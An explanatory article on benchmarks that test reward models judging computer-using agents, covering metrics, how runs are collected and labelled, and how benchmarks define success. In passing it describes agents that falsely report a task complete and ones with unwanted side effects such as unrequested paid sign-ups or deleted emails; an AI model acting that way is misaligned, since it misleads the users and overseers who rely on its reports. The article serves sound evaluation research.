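# Benchmarks for reward models that judge computer-using agents

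## What is a reward model for a computer-using agent?

A computer-using agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a graphical interface. It receives screenshots of a desktop, browser or phone and responds with clicks, scrolls and keystrokes (some agents can also use the command line). A reward model for such an agent judges from the record of a run whether the agent did the task. Developers use these judgments to score agents, select training data and drive reinforcement learning, so a mistaken judgment can distort any of the three. Since 2025, several research groups have built benchmarks that compare reward models' judgments with human labels on the same runs.

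Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a box of cereal from an online shop. The agent searches the shop, opens a product page, adds the cereal to the cart, then stops and reports that the task is complete. It never places the order. Most people would call this a failure, but the record of the run looks much like that of a success. It shows the right shop, the right product, no error message and a confident final message. A person or a program has to notice that the checkout never happened, and has to check thousands of other runs in the same way.

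### The run and the verdict

The record of a run is a trajectory. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CUARewardBench*, a benchmark of desktop runs, write it as

T = {q, o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

Here q is the instruction, oᵢ is the observation at step i (a single screenshot), aᵢ is the action and rᵢ is the agent's stated reasoning for that action. Each action changes the environment E, which produces the next screenshot: oᵢ₊₁ = E(oᵢ, aᵢ). In the cereal run, q is the instruction to buy cereal, aₙ₋₁ is the click on the cart button and oₙ is a page with one item in the cart. The model that chooses the actions is called the policy.

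A reward model R is then a function of the trajectory:

R(T) = (ŝ, {ĉ₁, …, ĉₙ₋₁})

The value ŝ is 1 if the reward model judges the run a success and 0 if it doesn't, and each ĉᵢ is the same kind of verdict on a single step. An outcome reward model returns only ŝ, while a process reward model returns the step verdicts. Lin and colleagues count a step as correct if it raises the probability that the run will succeed, so a failed run can consist mostly of correct steps. For example, the cereal agent's search, choice of product and click on the cart button all brought the purchase closer.

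Most reward models in this literature are judges, i.e. general vision-language or language models that are prompted to do the job without special training. They seldom receive T in full. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, an early test of such judges, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mostly gave them the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot, because earlier screenshots had not helped in preliminary trials. The judges compared in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) receive the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions by default.

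### A script, a person or a model

The traditional way to determine whether a run succeeded is to write a checking script, a program for one specific task that inspects the final state or answer. WebArena, a set of simulated websites with 812 tasks, has a handwritten test for each task, which might compare an element of a web page with a reference value. For the cereal task, a script could check the shop's database for a new order. It would cost almost nothing to run, and the agent's closing message would not affect the result.

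Scripts take a lot of work to write, because each new task needs its own program and the programmer has to foresee every acceptable way of finishing, such as buying a different but equally suitable box. Even careful scripts go wrong, and *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks, had to repair some of the checks. A script also needs the machine on which the agent worked. Sun and colleagues point out in the OSReward paper that scripts therefore can't judge stored runs whose environments no longer exist.

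A person can judge a stored run by reading it, without a program, but this is slow. Labelling the 1,019 trajectories in OSReward took roughly 800 hours of human work, or about 47 minutes per trajectory. That time covers three independent annotators for each run, a review by two senior annotators when the three disagreed, and a further check of the hardest cases.

Judging the same 1,019 runs once costs about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $45 with GPT-5.5, at the prices Sun and colleagues used in 2026. That is ten cents or less per verdict, far less than the cost of 47 minutes of a trained annotator's time. But reinforcement learning can require millions of verdicts, and a million would cost around $98,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $44,000 with GPT-5.5. The benchmarks are meant to test, among other things, whether cheaper judges are good enough.

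The three methods also have access to different evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates what the trajectory recorded, what the screen displays now, and what persists in files and databases. If an agent edits a document but never saves it, the last screenshot shows the new text while the file on disk still holds the old text. Lin and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an agent correctly used the image editor GIMP to compress a picture to under 600 KB, but no screenshot displayed the file size, so the reward model had no evidence of the success. A person with only the screenshots couldn't have confirmed it either, whereas a script could read the size directly. But a script covers only what its author thought to check. If the cereal agent placed the order and also deleted the user's saved address, a script that tested only for the order would pass it.

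VeriCUA is designed to collect both kinds of evidence. After the agent stops, this verifier explores the application, lists the requirements in the instruction, and chooses for each one whether to look at the screen or to read files and databases with code. The agent's claim of completion can guide the search but is not enough on its own to satisfy a requirement. The verifier can abstain when the evidence is inconclusive. This makes the distinction between a script and a reward model less clear, because the model writes and runs its own checks. It can do so only while the machine is still available, so for a stored run it has to rely on the recording.

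### What the verdicts are for

The simplest use of a reward model is to score agents. When a set of tasks has no script to check whether a run succeeded, the model can judge each run, and the share of runs it accepts becomes the agent's success rate.

In filtered fine-tuning, the policy attempts many tasks, the reward model accepts some of the runs, and developers train the policy to imitate those. A false positive (a failed run that the reward model accepts) directly harms training, because the cereal run would enter the training set as an example of how to buy cereal. A false negative (a successful run that the reward model rejects) only wastes a run. Lin and colleagues list three agent-training projects from 2025, SEAgent, OpenCUA and GUI-OWL, as having filtered runs with reward models. Human demonstrations may need filtering too. Pan and colleagues checked some from Android-in-the-Wild,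 a large dataset of phone use, and found that about 36% were unsuccessful, with people stopping early or doing the wrong task.

In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes the reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The low rewards given to rejected runs also change the policy, so a false negative can push it away from something that worked. Policy and reward model are separate roles, but one model can fill both. UI-TARS-2, another agent from 2025, served as its own outcome reward model for general web tasks.

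### From the first comparisons to the benchmarks

Before they used models as judges, researchers often scored phone agents by action matching, in which the agent sees the first part of a human demonstration and has to predict the person's next action. This method ignores how errors build up over a run and penalises any route the person did not take. Its scores could be misleading. Pan and colleagues found that one version of an agent called Auto-UI beat a smaller version on action matching while completing almost no tasks.

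They instead had a model judge the whole run, and compared its verdicts with those of WebArena's scripts. GPT-4V, which was given the screenshot directly, agreed with the scripts on 80.6% of tasks. A two-stage judge agreed on 82.1%. A smaller vision model first described the screenshots in words, and GPT-4 then judged the run from that text. The vision model was not shown the instruction, because when it was, it tended to describe things that were not on the screen. On 120 Android tasks, the best judge agreed with human judgments 92.9% of the time.

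Roughly 80% agreement was enough to make the judge useful. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues sampled 737 runs on 80 iPhone tasks, kept the steps that their judge rated as progress, and fine-tuned the policy on those steps. The policy had completed 8 of 52 test tasks before fine-tuning and completed 14 after. Fine-tuning on all the steps gave 11, so the filter added only three tasks, which is weak evidence that it helps. A larger Android experiment is more convincing. Of 96 test tasks, the original policy completed 15, the policy trained without a filter averaged 18.9 over three training runs, and the policy trained with it averaged 26.

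Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on how the judge's verdict is used. When the judge was also used during a run to signal that the agent should reflect and try again, false negatives seemed to do more harm. An agent that had to repeat a task it had already finished nearly always failed the second time.

Training projects adopted the method faster than researchers tested it. In October 2025, Lin and colleagues described the effectiveness of existing reward models for these agents as largely unverified, partly because many developers had released neither their code nor a detailed description. If a policy improves after training, that is some evidence that its reward model works, but it doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong or whether they were too lenient or too strict. Measuring those errors requires comparing the verdicts with trusted labels.

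### How to read the scores

Every benchmark of this kind calculates its scores from four counts. The counts below are for GLM-4.5V-106B, an open vision-language model, on the 272 labelled trajectories of *CUARewardBench*, using the stricter of the benchmark's two outcome prompts. They are calculated from the percentages in the October 2025 paper.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
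| Reward model accepts | 107 (true positives) | 22 (false positives) | 129 |
| Reward model rejects | 32 (false negatives) | 111 (true negatives) | 143 |
| Total | 139 | 133 | 272 |

All the usual metrics come from this table.

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of accepted runs that truly succeeded | 107 / 129 | 82.9% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of rejected runs that truly failed | 111 / 143 | 77.6% |
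| Success recall | Share of truly successful runs that the model accepts | 107 / 139 | 77.0% |
| Failure recall | Share of truly failed runs that the model rejects | 111 / 133 | 83.5% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 218 / 272 | 80.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of success recall and failure recall | (77.0 + 83.5) / 2 | 80.2% |

Papers often call success recall "recall" and failure recall "specificity". Some instead report the false positive rate, which is 100% minus failure recall (16.5% here).

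Precision and negative predictive value measure how often the reward model is right when it judges a run a success or a failure, respectively. The two recalls measure the share of truly successful runs and the share of truly failed runs that it identifies correctly. Lin and colleagues give priority to precision and negative predictive value. They argue that a developer can make up for good runs that the filter discards by sampling more, while wrong rewards go straight into the training. That is reasonable, but they did not train any agents to test it. A drawback of precision and negative predictive value is that both shift with the base rate, the share of runs in the set that truly succeeded.

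Accuracy alone doesn't show which kinds of errors a model makes. When the same model judges the same runs with the more relaxed prompt, accuracy barely moves, from 80.1% to 82.0%, but false positives rise from 22 to 39 and false negatives fall from 32 to 10. Switching from the strict prompt to the relaxed one reduces the share of successes the model rejects from 23% to 7%, but raises the share of failures it accepts from 17% to 29%, a pattern known as leniency bias. A developer who wants clean data for filtered fine-tuning would prefer the strict prompt, despite its lower accuracy.

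Errors can also cancel out in the overall success rate. With the strict prompt, the reward model accepts 129 runs when 139 succeeded, so it estimates a success rate of 47.4% instead of the true 51.1%. That is fairly close despite 54 wrong verdicts, and it may be accurate enough for a rough score of an agent. It is less reassuring in training, where each verdict applies to its own run.

Cohen's kappa deals with a different weakness of accuracy, namely that two raters will agree on many runs by luck. The formula is

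κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect from chance. In the table, pₒ is 0.801. The reward model accepts 47.4% of the runs, and 51.1% carry the human label "success". If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "success" on 24.2% of the runs (0.474 × 0.511) and both would say "failure" on 25.7% (0.526 × 0.489), so pₑ is 0.499. Kappa is therefore (0.801 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499), or about 0.60. The reward model covers 60% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

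The correction for chance agreement matters most when one outcome is rare. The WebArena agent that Pan and colleagues judged succeeded on about 16% of its tasks. A judge that rejected every run would have had a kappa of zero, yet it would have agreed with the scripts about 84% of the time, more often than their best judge did.

Kappa treats the two raters alike, so researchers can also use it to compare two judges. In the OSReward study, Sun and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.71 between pairs of top judges. A high kappa between judges doesn't prove that they are accurate, because two judges that make the same mistakes will also agree.

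## How is a benchmark built from recorded runs?

To build a benchmark, researchers choose tasks, have agents attempt them, select which recorded runs to keep, and obtain a trusted label for each of those runs. Each of these choices affects what the score measures, and the same reward model can get quite different scores on two sets of runs.

### The tasks

The quickest source of tasks is an existing benchmark for agents. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) took 351 tasks from five benchmarks for web agents. WebArena and VisualWebArena each supplied 100 tasks on self-hosted websites such as a shop and a forum. AssistantBench supplied 33 questions for the agent to research on the live web, and WorkArena and WorkArena++ together supplied 118 office tasks on ServiceNow, a commercial platform. The cereal purchase in the previous section is based on one of the VisualWebArena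 tasks, which was to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box.

For WebArena, Lù and colleagues grouped the tasks by website and by type of checking script, then drew up to eight tasks from each group. This gave 18 or 19 tasks on each of five websites and eight on Wikipedia. Spreading the tasks evenly stops one common kind from dominating the score, but the sample then has a different mix of tasks from WebArena, so the overall score doesn't estimate how well a judge would do on WebArena as a whole. The researchers also left out the hardest level of WorkArena++, which was too difficult for the agents of early 2025 and would have added little except failures.

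*CUARewardBench* takes its tasks only from OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks on Ubuntu in programs such as LibreOffice, GIMP and Thunderbird. It excludes OSWorld's infeasible tasks, where the right response is to report that the request can't be carried out, so it doesn't test whether a reward model gives an agent credit for a justified refusal. AgentRewardBench partly covers this with 21 tasks from a WorkArena++ category of infeasible requests.

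Two benchmarks from 2026 also borrow their tasks. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds OGRBench from five agent benchmarks that together cover Android, Ubuntu, Windows, macOS and the web. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds CUAVerifierBench, a joint project of Microsoft and Browserbase, from two sets of web tasks, WebTailBench and Online-Mind2Web.

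Designers chose many of the borrowed tasks because a script could check the result, so these are the tasks for which a developer least needs a reward model. For OSReward, Sun and colleagues wanted open-ended tasks that no script could check, so they built their own environments. Their Ubuntu machine has about thirty applications and real files of about twenty types. The Windows machine has about twenty applications, several of them already logged in. On the Android phone, they planted distractors such as decoy messages and look-alike files. An agent can then attach the wrong one of two similar files, and a reward model has to detect the error.

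After trying out these environments, annotators drafted about 1,500 instructions, sometimes with help from AI tools or software manuals. Other annotators checked whether each instruction was clear and possible to carry out, and about 800 passed. The web instructions seem less new than the rest because Sun and colleagues drew on an existing pool of web tasks, though people vetted every instruction in the benchmark.

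### The agents

A benchmark built only from weak agents' runs could make judging look easier than it is. A weak agent may click a disabled button until it runs out of steps, which is easy for a judge to spot. A stronger agent may do almost everything right but overlook one condition in the instruction, which is harder to spot.

To build AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues recorded runs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. All four ran in the same software with the same limits on input and output, so differences between the runs should come from the models. On WebArena, the experts who labelled the runs found that Claude had succeeded on 55% of the test tasks and Llama on 22%.

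CUARewardBench uses runs from seven agents with success rates on OSWorld between 25.9% and 50.8%. Some agents appear twice with different step limits, making ten configurations. OGRBench uses runs from eight models, ranging from a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For OSReward, one to three agents attempted each instruction, with models from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families. Sun and colleagues wanted this variety because the families differ in how much they explain their actions and in how they fail.

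All 246 runs in CUAVerifierBench come from one small agent, Fara-7B. The benchmark's scores therefore measure how well a verifier (the paper's word for a reward model) judges Fara-7B, and a verifier might do worse on an agent that fails in other ways. Rosset and colleagues also compared verifiers on runs by GPT-5, but those runs have no human labels, so the comparison could only measure how often the other verifiers agreed with the team's own.

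All four agent models in AgentRewardBench are also among its judges, so each sometimes grades its own runs. The success rates show little sign that judges are more easily convinced by reasoning in their own style. On WebArena, GPT-4o as a judge overestimated the success rate of the GPT-4o agent by 8 percentage points, that of Claude by 9 and that of Qwen by 19. This is weak evidence, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected runs partly cancel out in a success rate.

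A run can also come from a person. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ExeVRM, a reward model that judges a run from a video with one screenshot per step, without the agent's reasoning or actions. They set aside part of their data as a test set, ExeVR-Bench, which began as four groups of 200 runs. One group contains agent runs on only ten OSWorld tasks. The other three cover Ubuntu, macOS/Windows, and Android, and draw on AgentNet and ScaleCUA, two datasets made for training agents. AgentNet consists of demonstrations by people.

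The group with ten tasks has an average of 20 runs per task. A judge can't do well there by guessing from the instruction whether the agent succeeded, because the instruction is the same for every run of a task. But a judge that misunderstands one task could get a tenth of the group wrong.

### Which runs to keep

The simplest approach is to keep every run, and AgentRewardBench nearly does. Three of its four models attempted all 351 tasks, producing 1,053 runs. Llama 3.3 can't process images, so it skipped the 100 VisualWebArena tasks, and it repeatedly timed out on two others. Its 249 runs bring the total to 1,302. Lù and colleagues put the runs from 51 tasks in a development set, for tuning a judge's prompt, and the runs from the other 300 in a test set. Because they split the runs by task, no task used for tuning appears in the test set.

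*CUARewardBench* is much more selective. It uses a public collection of OSWorld runs but excludes every task on which no agent succeeded and every task on which eight or more of the ten configurations succeeded. With those tasks included, a judge could have scored well just by recognising very hard and very easy instructions. On the remaining tasks, some agents succeeded and others failed, so the judge has to look at the run.

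The rule against impossible tasks alone removed more than a quarter of the tasks, because at least one agent had succeeded on only 72.3% of them. The benchmark therefore leaves out runs on tasks that no agent solved. A reward model has to reject such runs in training, where a policy attempts many tasks that are beyond it.

The same team kept only runs of fewer than 25 steps, mainly to limit the cost of annotation. This probably makes the benchmark easier. Sun and colleagues found that the pooled accuracy of eight judges on OSWorld runs fell from 76% to 57% once a run was longer than 16 steps. They also found that failed runs are markedly longer than successful ones in OSReward, where runs can have up to 100 steps. A length limit therefore probably removes more failures than successes, especially failures in which the agent wanders for a long time.

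The counts for *CUARewardBench* in this section come from the October 2025 version. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version gives the same ten software categories, seven agents and range of success rates, but different results for the team's best method, which combines several models and prompts. Its precision fell from 89.8% to 88.0% and its negative predictive value rose from 93.3% to 95.3%, so something in the data, labels or procedure must have changed.

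For OSReward, Sun and colleagues removed runs that went wrong for reasons outside the agent's control, such as a website that persistently blocked automated visitors, a network failure or a frozen machine. This left 1,128 runs. They discarded another 109 during annotation because of remaining quality problems, leaving 1,019. A failure in the benchmark should therefore be the agent's fault, but a reward model in use will also have to judge blocked and unclear runs.

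CUAVerifierBench treats blocked runs differently. Rosset and colleagues collected separate labels for whether the agent achieved the user's goal and how well it carried out the task under the circumstances. An agent that finds the right product but then hits a login wall fails on the goal but still does well on execution. The two labels would rarely differ if the team had removed all such runs.

### What the annotators see

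Six experts who do research on web agents labelled the runs in AgentRewardBench. A purpose-built interface showed them the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. If the screenshots were not enough, they could consult the website itself and its accessibility tree, a text outline of the elements on a page. For each run, they recorded whether it achieved the goal, whether the agent did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. Most runs had one labeller, but a second expert also labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs to check consistency. The group discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

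OSReward's six annotators, all graduate students in computer science, spent time using the applications before they labelled anything. Then they replayed each run step by step, read every screenshot, thought and action, and had to write down the reason for their verdict. When the three annotators of a run disagreed, the senior reviewers could see from the written reasons what the disagreement was about.

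The people who label a run often see more of it than the reward model does. The OSReward judges, for example, normally get only the last five screenshots, so they miss any decisive evidence that the annotators saw only in earlier ones. A wrong verdict may then result from missing evidence rather than poor reasoning, so the score depends on how the researchers chose to present the run as well as on the judge.

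Seeing too much information can also bias annotators. One of CUAVerifierBench's two parts contains 106 Online-Mind2Web runs, labelled by annotators hired through Browserbase. After the annotators practised on ten runs with known answers, at least two judged each of the 106 runs, with a third to break ties. In the first stage, they saw the instruction, the run and an unscored list of criteria for the task, but not the verdict of the Universal Verifier, the reward model that the paper introduces. In the second stage, they saw its verdict and scores and stated whether they agreed.

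The two stages make it possible to measure how much the verdict influences annotators. But the Universal Verifier also uses a list of criteria, and if the annotators' list came from the same system, the first stage was not fully independent either. Annotators who work through the same criteria as the verifier are more likely to reach the same conclusion.

The other part of CUAVerifierBench, 140 WebTailBench runs labelled by in-house experts, has a different weakness, because Rosset and colleagues used these runs to develop the Universal Verifier. One of them revised the verifier over 32 experiments in three weeks, guided by its agreement with the human labels. Repeatedly adjusting a system to a set of runs tends to make it look better on those runs than on new ones, so the 106 Browserbase runs are the better test of this verifier. The problem is smaller for other reward models, whose developers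 had not worked with either set.

Li and colleagues labeled the 1,409 runs in OGRBench using the checking rules of the five original benchmarks, without annotators. This cost almost nothing, but it means the benchmark measures agreement with those rules, including their mistakes. If a rule rejects a correct answer because of its wording, a judge that accepts the answer loses a point.

### The balance of successes and failures

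Builders partly choose the share of successful runs in a benchmark. *CUARewardBench* aimed for a nearly even split. Li and colleagues sampled runs to get between 45% and 55% successes, and ended up with 700 successes and 709 failures. OSReward has 440 successes and 579 failures.

AgentRewardBench keeps the mix of successes and failures that the agents produced, and most of its runs failed. About 27% of the test runs from its three largest sources (WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++) succeeded, calculated from the individual agents' success rates. The published error rates for CUAVerifierBench imply that roughly 58% of its in-house runs succeeded, but only about 16% of its Browserbase runs did.

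These differences have a large effect on precision. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of truly successful runs and rejects 80% of truly failed ones, whatever the benchmark. Its precision would be

precision = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

where b is the base rate. That gives 81% on *CUARewardBench*, about 60% on the three main parts of AgentRewardBench, about 85% on the in-house runs of CUAVerifierBench and only 43% on the Browserbase runs. The judge is equally good in all four cases. Precision figures from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable unless the base rates are similar.

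Having few successes also makes some scores unreliable. If 16% of the 106 Browserbase runs succeeded, that is about 17 runs, and a verifier's success recall falls by about 6 percentage points for each one it wrongly rejects.

A benchmark can be balanced overall but imbalanced within its parts. In one of the set-ups that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini accepted no runs, so its overall accuracy was 50.3%, the share of failures in the whole benchmark. On the macOS runs it scored 79.2%, because about four in five of those runs are failures. On macOS, an accuracy of 80% is therefore hardly better than rejecting every run, though it would be a strong result on Ubuntu.

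Song and colleagues had the opposite problem, because AgentNet and ScaleCUA contain mostly successful runs. They created failures by changing the instruction but not the run. They gave GPT-5.2 part of a successful run and had it write a new instruction that was plausible on the same screens but that the run didn't fulfil. For example, a run in which someone buys cereal might be paired with an instruction to buy rice. People then checked the pairs and kept only the good ones. After the team removed unsolvable tasks, 789 instances remained, almost exactly half of them failures.

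A failure of this kind differs a lot from a natural one because the person or agent in the video competently did a different task from the one in the instruction. The reward model has to detect the mismatch, but it doesn't have to judge an agent that gets stuck, forgets to save a file or stops before the checkout.

ExeVRM also had an advantage, because its training data contained failures made in the same way. The results are consistent with this advantage. Across all of ExeVR-Bench, the larger version of ExeVRM had an accuracy of 84.7%, ahead of the best general model, Seed-2.0 Pro, at 80.3%. On the agent runs from OSWorld tasks, where the failures are real, ExeVRM scored 82.5%, behind Seed-2.0 Pro at 85.1%.

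### OSReward-Hard

When most runs in a benchmark are easy to judge, good and mediocre reward models can score similarly. Sun and colleagues therefore selected 284 difficult runs from OSReward for a subset called OSReward-Hard. They chose mainly runs on which the three annotators had disagreed, assuming that runs that confuse trained people will often confuse models too. They could instead have collected runs that certain judges got wrong, but this would have guaranteed those judges low scores.

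Annotators may disagree about a run because one of them was careless or the instruction was ambiguous, rather than because the run is difficult. Senior reviewers therefore re-examined 373 candidates. They kept 284 and returned 89 to the main set, some because the disagreement had not come from difficulty and others to keep the intended mix of platforms and outcomes. They also corrected 18 wrong labels.

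Nearly 5% of the candidates were therefore still mislabelled after the normal procedure. The error rate is probably lower among the other OSReward runs, which are easier, but those did not go through the extra review. At least 91 of the 373 candidates must have had unanimous labels, because the annotators had disagreed on only 282 runs in total.

Sun and colleagues also raised the share of failures to about 70% to test how easily a judge mistakes false successes (failed runs in which the agent declares the task complete) for real ones. A judge that rejected every run in OSReward-Hard would be 69.7% accurate, so balanced accuracy is more informative than accuracy alone.

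Judges do worse on the subset mainly because its runs are harder to judge. The subset also contains more failures, which judges are too lenient to catch reliably, but this explains only a small part of the drop. GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 81.0% on the full set to 39.4% on the subset. If only the share of failures had changed, it would have fallen to about 77%.

### Reused runs and fresh runs

The table compares the benchmarks in order of publication. The success rates of AgentRewardBench and CUAVerifierBench are the calculated figures from above.

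| Benchmark | Runs | Platforms | Tasks | Source of the runs | Source of the labels | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench (April 2025) | 1,302 | Web | 351 from five benchmarks | New runs by four models | Six experts, mostly one per run | About 27% on the three largest sources |
| *CUARewardBench* (October 2025) | 272 | Ubuntu | OSWorld | Public runs by seven agents | Human annotators | 51% |
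| OGRBench (March 2026) | 1,409 | Web, Android, Ubuntu, Windows, macOS | Five benchmarks | Runs by eight models | Checking rules of the five benchmarks | 50% |
| ExeVR-Bench (March 2026) | 789 | Ubuntu, Windows, macOS, Android | OSWorld, AgentNet, ScaleCUA | Existing agent runs and human demonstrations | Existing labels, plus mismatched instructions as failures | 50% |
| CUAVerifierBench (April 2026) | 140 + 106 | Web | WebTailBench and Online-Mind2Web | Runs by one agent | In-house experts (140), Browserbase annotators (106) | About 58% and 16% |
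| OSReward (July 2026) | 1,019 | Web, Windows, Ubuntu, Android | About 800 vetted instructions | New runs by four model families | Three annotators per run, senior review of splits | 43% |
| OSReward-Hard (July 2026) | 284 | As OSReward | Subset of OSReward | As OSReward | As OSReward, plus a further review | 30% |

Five of the six teams describe their benchmark as a first, each in a different respect. Lù and colleagues call AgentRewardBench the first benchmark to test language-model judges on web agents. *CUARewardBench* describes its benchmark as the first to test both outcome and process reward models on computer-using agents. Li and colleagues call OGRBench the first broad benchmark of outcome rewards to span phones, the web and desktops. Rosset and colleagues call CUAVerifierBench the first benchmark specifically designed to measure verifiers on both process and outcome. Their claim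 differs from that of *CUARewardBench* because "process" refers to labels on individual steps in *CUARewardBench* and to a score for how well the agent carried out the whole task in CUAVerifierBench.

Sun and colleagues say that OSReward is, to their knowledge, the first to measure judges across platforms on fresh runs with human labels. With these qualifications, the five claims are compatible. Sun and colleagues also say more broadly that no earlier study had measured how reliably models judge runs across platforms. This is hard to reconcile with OGRBench, which had done so four months earlier, though its labels came from scripts.

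Reusing material saves a lot of work. CUARewardBench needed only new labels, with no new agent runs, and OGRBench needed no annotators. OSReward required building four environments and writing the instructions, in addition to the 800 hours of labelling.

The saving also lets a team include more runs, which makes the scores more precise. If a judge's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy will usually be within about 8 percentage points of that on 106 runs, 5 points on 272 runs, and 2.5 points on 1,019 runs. The margins should be slightly wider where several runs share a task, because a judge's mistakes on the same task tend to be correlated.

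Sun and colleagues object to reusing recorded runs for three reasons. The runs depend on the agents and step limits chosen by whoever first recorded them, the labels may come from faulty scripts, and some of the old instructions are too ambiguous to have a right answer. In their pilot study, even the best judges disagreed with the verifiers of existing benchmarks on about a quarter of desktop runs, though this doesn't show whether the judges or the verifiers were wrong.

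The objection about labels applies fully to OGRBench but much less to CUARewardBench, whose team labelled every run by hand even though OSWorld's scripts had already given a result. CUARewardBench still reflects OSWorld's tasks and the behaviour of agents from 2025.

Public tasks and runs can also end up in a reward model's training data. SE-WSM, one of the models tested in *CUARewardBench*, was trained on 860 runs on 43 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, and the benchmark contains 30 Chrome runs from the same source. Some of the test tasks may therefore have been in its training data. Sun and colleagues checked for this problem in the reward models they trained by comparing every training instruction with every instruction in OSReward, and found no pair that was too similar.

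However, the OSReward runs are now public too, so developers of future reward models can train on them, deliberately or not. The agents that produced them will also become outdated as newer agents avoid the old mistakes and make different ones. To keep such a benchmark current, a team would have to record and label new runs regularly, paying most of the original cost each time.

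## What counts as success, and who decides?

A benchmark score measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels, so it depends on what the labellers counted as a success. The four benchmarks labelled by annotators define success differently, mainly in how they treat unwanted side effects and answers that the agent gave without looking them up.

### Four definitions

For *CUARewardBench*, annotators check that the computer ended up in the state the instruction asked for and that the agent left behind no unintended change that someone would have to correct. Harmless extra steps, such as stray clicks on the desktop, don't matter.

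In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues labeled side effects separately from success. If an agent buys the requested product along with several irrelevant ones, the experts can record both success and side effects. A judge's main score depends only on the success label.

OSReward counts a run as a failure if the agent answers a question without finding or checking the answer in the environment, even if the answer is correct. Sun and colleagues call this standard deliberately strict. It makes sense for training, because rewarding lucky guesses would encourage guessing. Annotators consider side effects only after they have judged a run a success. They then rate its "alignment", and a lasting unwanted change gets the lowest rating, 0, so a run can still count as a success if the agent deletes an email it was only supposed to read.

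In CUAVerifierBench, a task succeeds if a reasonable user would consider it done. Rosset and colleagues assume that such a user cares about the main purpose of the request. The user would probably accept a restaurant booking through OpenTable after asking for Resy, and wouldn't mind if the agent rounded $5.95 to $6, but would not accept an unrequested warranty or a made-up claim.

To compare the rules, suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest oat cereal in an online shop and report how much sugar a serving contains. The agent orders the right box but also enrols the user in a paid delivery club at the checkout. It then gives the correct amount of sugar from memory, without opening the nutrition label. The table applies each benchmark's written rules to this run and to two versions that each have only one of the flaws.

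| Benchmark | Both flaws | Only the sugar figure from memory | Only the delivery club |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUARewardBench | Failure | Success | Failure |
| AgentRewardBench | Success, with a side effect | Success | Success, with a side effect |
| OSReward | Failure | Failure | Success, with alignment 0 |
| CUAVerifierBench | Failure | Unclear | Failure |

The original run succeeds under one set of rules and fails under three. It fails under OSReward because of the sugar figure, and the delivery club is enough to fail it under CUARewardBench and CUAVerifierBench. The unclear case depends on whether an annotator counts a correct figure from memory as made up.

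The difference over side effects changes few labels in the existing data. The published recall figures imply that the experts flagged side effects in 72 of AgentRewardBench's 1,106 test runs, and some of those runs had failed anyway. In OSReward, only one of the 440 successful runs had a lasting unwanted effect, and another 59 had minor ones. OSReward's rule about answers probably matters more, especially on the web, where fact-finding is the most common type of task in the pool Sun and colleagues used.

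Two teams can label the same runs differently. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled as successes, and rejected eight of them under their own guidelines. They call this a false positive rate of about 27%, but it is the share of runs labelled as successes that they consider failures (100% minus precision). With only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 44%. The count also doesn't show how many of the rejections came from differences between the guidelines and how many from mistakes by the original experts.

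A reward model can lose points by applying a reasonable definition of success that differs from the benchmark's. The OSReward prompt avoids this by stating the rule about answers, and Lù and colleagues ask the judge they designed the same questions as their experts. By contrast, *CUARewardBench* tests models with prompts from other projects. Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with two older verifiers, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, which other teams had designed for other benchmarks. The Universal Verifier may have done better partly because it was built around the guidelines that the annotators followed.

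### How often people agree

Even people who share a definition of success disagree about some runs. In AgentRewardBench, two experts gave the same success label to 89.3% of the runs they both judged. All were WebArena runs by the GPT-4o agent, so the figure may not hold for the other agents or the harder office tasks. If the second expert accepted about as many runs as the first, Cohen's kappa is about 0.78.

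Agreement was lower in OSReward, where all three annotators agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs in the first round of labelling, before any senior review. Sun and colleagues also report a pairwise agreement of 83.3%, which follows from the first figure because two of the three pairs disagree whenever the annotators split.

Their third statistic is a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797. Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of annotators:

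α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement between pairs of labels, and Dₑ is the rate expected by chance. In OSReward, Dₒ is 0.167. With only two labels, Dₑ can't be much higher than 0.5, so the ordinary alpha can't exceed about 0.67. If 43% of the labels were "success", as in the finished benchmark, alpha would be about 0.66. The calibration must therefore have raised the reported figure, but Sun and colleagues don't define the calibration. The 0.66 figure is better for comparison with other benchmarks.

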